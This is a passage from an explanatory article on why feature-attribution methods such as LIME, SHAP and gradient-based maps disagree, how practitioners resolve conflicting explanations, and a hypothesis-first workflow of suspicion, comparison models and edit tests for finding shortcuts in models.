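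The researchers turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For example, if two methods each list five features and share three of them, the agreement is 0.6. This score should be compared with chance. In a dataset with only seven features, 0.6 is the lowest possible score for two lists of five, and random lists average 0.71. The researchers used five of seven features in one of their main experiments, so the stricter measures, which also compare order and direction, are more informative there.

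Attribution methods often disagreed on tabular, text and image data. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole objects or regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored pixels.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Plain gradients and gradient × input consistently disagreed on the tables, and the tagged-horse model illustrates why they can. On an untagged horse, the gradient is high for the missing tag because it measures how the score would change if a tag appeared. Gradient × input measures what contributed to the present score, so it attributes the whole score to the horse.

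Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations of a model that predicted criminal risk scores. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data (23%).

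Fourteen participants said they encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five gave no way to resolve the conflicts. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Another response is to train models so that attribution methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could make explanations less confusing, but methods can agree and still be wrong, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment.

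### How choosing the plausible map hides a fault

Suppose a developer runs both gradient methods on the untagged horse, and one highlights the animal while the other gives most of its attribution to an empty corner. The developer keeps the first result because it looks right and dismisses the second as noise. But only the second indicated that adding a tag would change the prediction.

Running more attribution methods makes a developer more likely to miss a shortcut if they keep whichever map looks best. Suppose six methods each have an independent 70% chance of showing the shortcut. The chance that all six show it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so about 88% of the time the developer will have at least one map that doesn't. Real methods are not independent, which reduces the bias but doesn't change its direction.

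Choosing a method by its results has the same problem. The company that supplied Shapley values to lenders told Bhatt and colleagues that LIME gave results that did not match human intuition. A surprising explanation may accurately describe a faulty model, although LIME can also be unstable, which may have been a good reason to prefer Shapley values. One participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that this could indicate biased data. An edit test could have shown whether the model relied on those two features.

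### A better working order

These studies support a different way of working, in which the developer decides what would count as a fault before seeing any attributions. For the income model, it would have four steps:

1. State a suspicion. Income should change gradually with age, so a jump at a single age would suggest a fault in the data.
2. Choose inputs that contain the cue. Look at people recorded as 38, including those the model classified correctly, and compare them with people aged 37 and 39.
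3. Compare with a sound model. Retrain without the records of 38-year-olds and check whether the spike disappears.
4. Confirm by an edit test. Change a person's age from 38 to 37, leave everything else alone and see how far the prediction falls.

One participant observed by Kaur and colleagues explained why a developer needs to start with a suspicion: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me." The developer should suspect a specific cue. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a general warning about shortcuts did not lower the median rating that SmoothGrad users gave the faulty model. The developer should also write down what result would count against the suspicion, which makes it harder to explain away an odd plot or accept only supporting examples.

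Domain experts can often make better guesses about a model's faults than its builders can, which is one reason to involve the "model breakers" that Hong and colleagues describe. Participants in the bird study used the expert notes both to form ideas about faults and to check them.

The second step should include correct predictions, since a shortcut like the water in the hooded merganser pictures may cause no visible errors. If no available input contains the cue, the developer can add it to some inputs. The third step helps avoid false alarms, but one comparison model may not be enough, because two models that both work properly can produce quite different maps. Training several comparison models from different random starting points shows how much variation to expect.

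The edit test is worth doing even when attributions look normal, because attribution methods can miss a cue such as blur. It also needs a control, like the random patches in DeGrave and colleagues' marker test, since any alteration might change the prediction.

Developers still need some open-ended searching to find suspicions to test in this order. They can look through attributions for correct predictions in each class, or cluster them, and test anything odd on other inputs. None of these interview and observation studies compared the full procedure with people's usual habits. Training comparison models is likely to take the most resources, and a developer who can't do that can still run an edit test on the original model.
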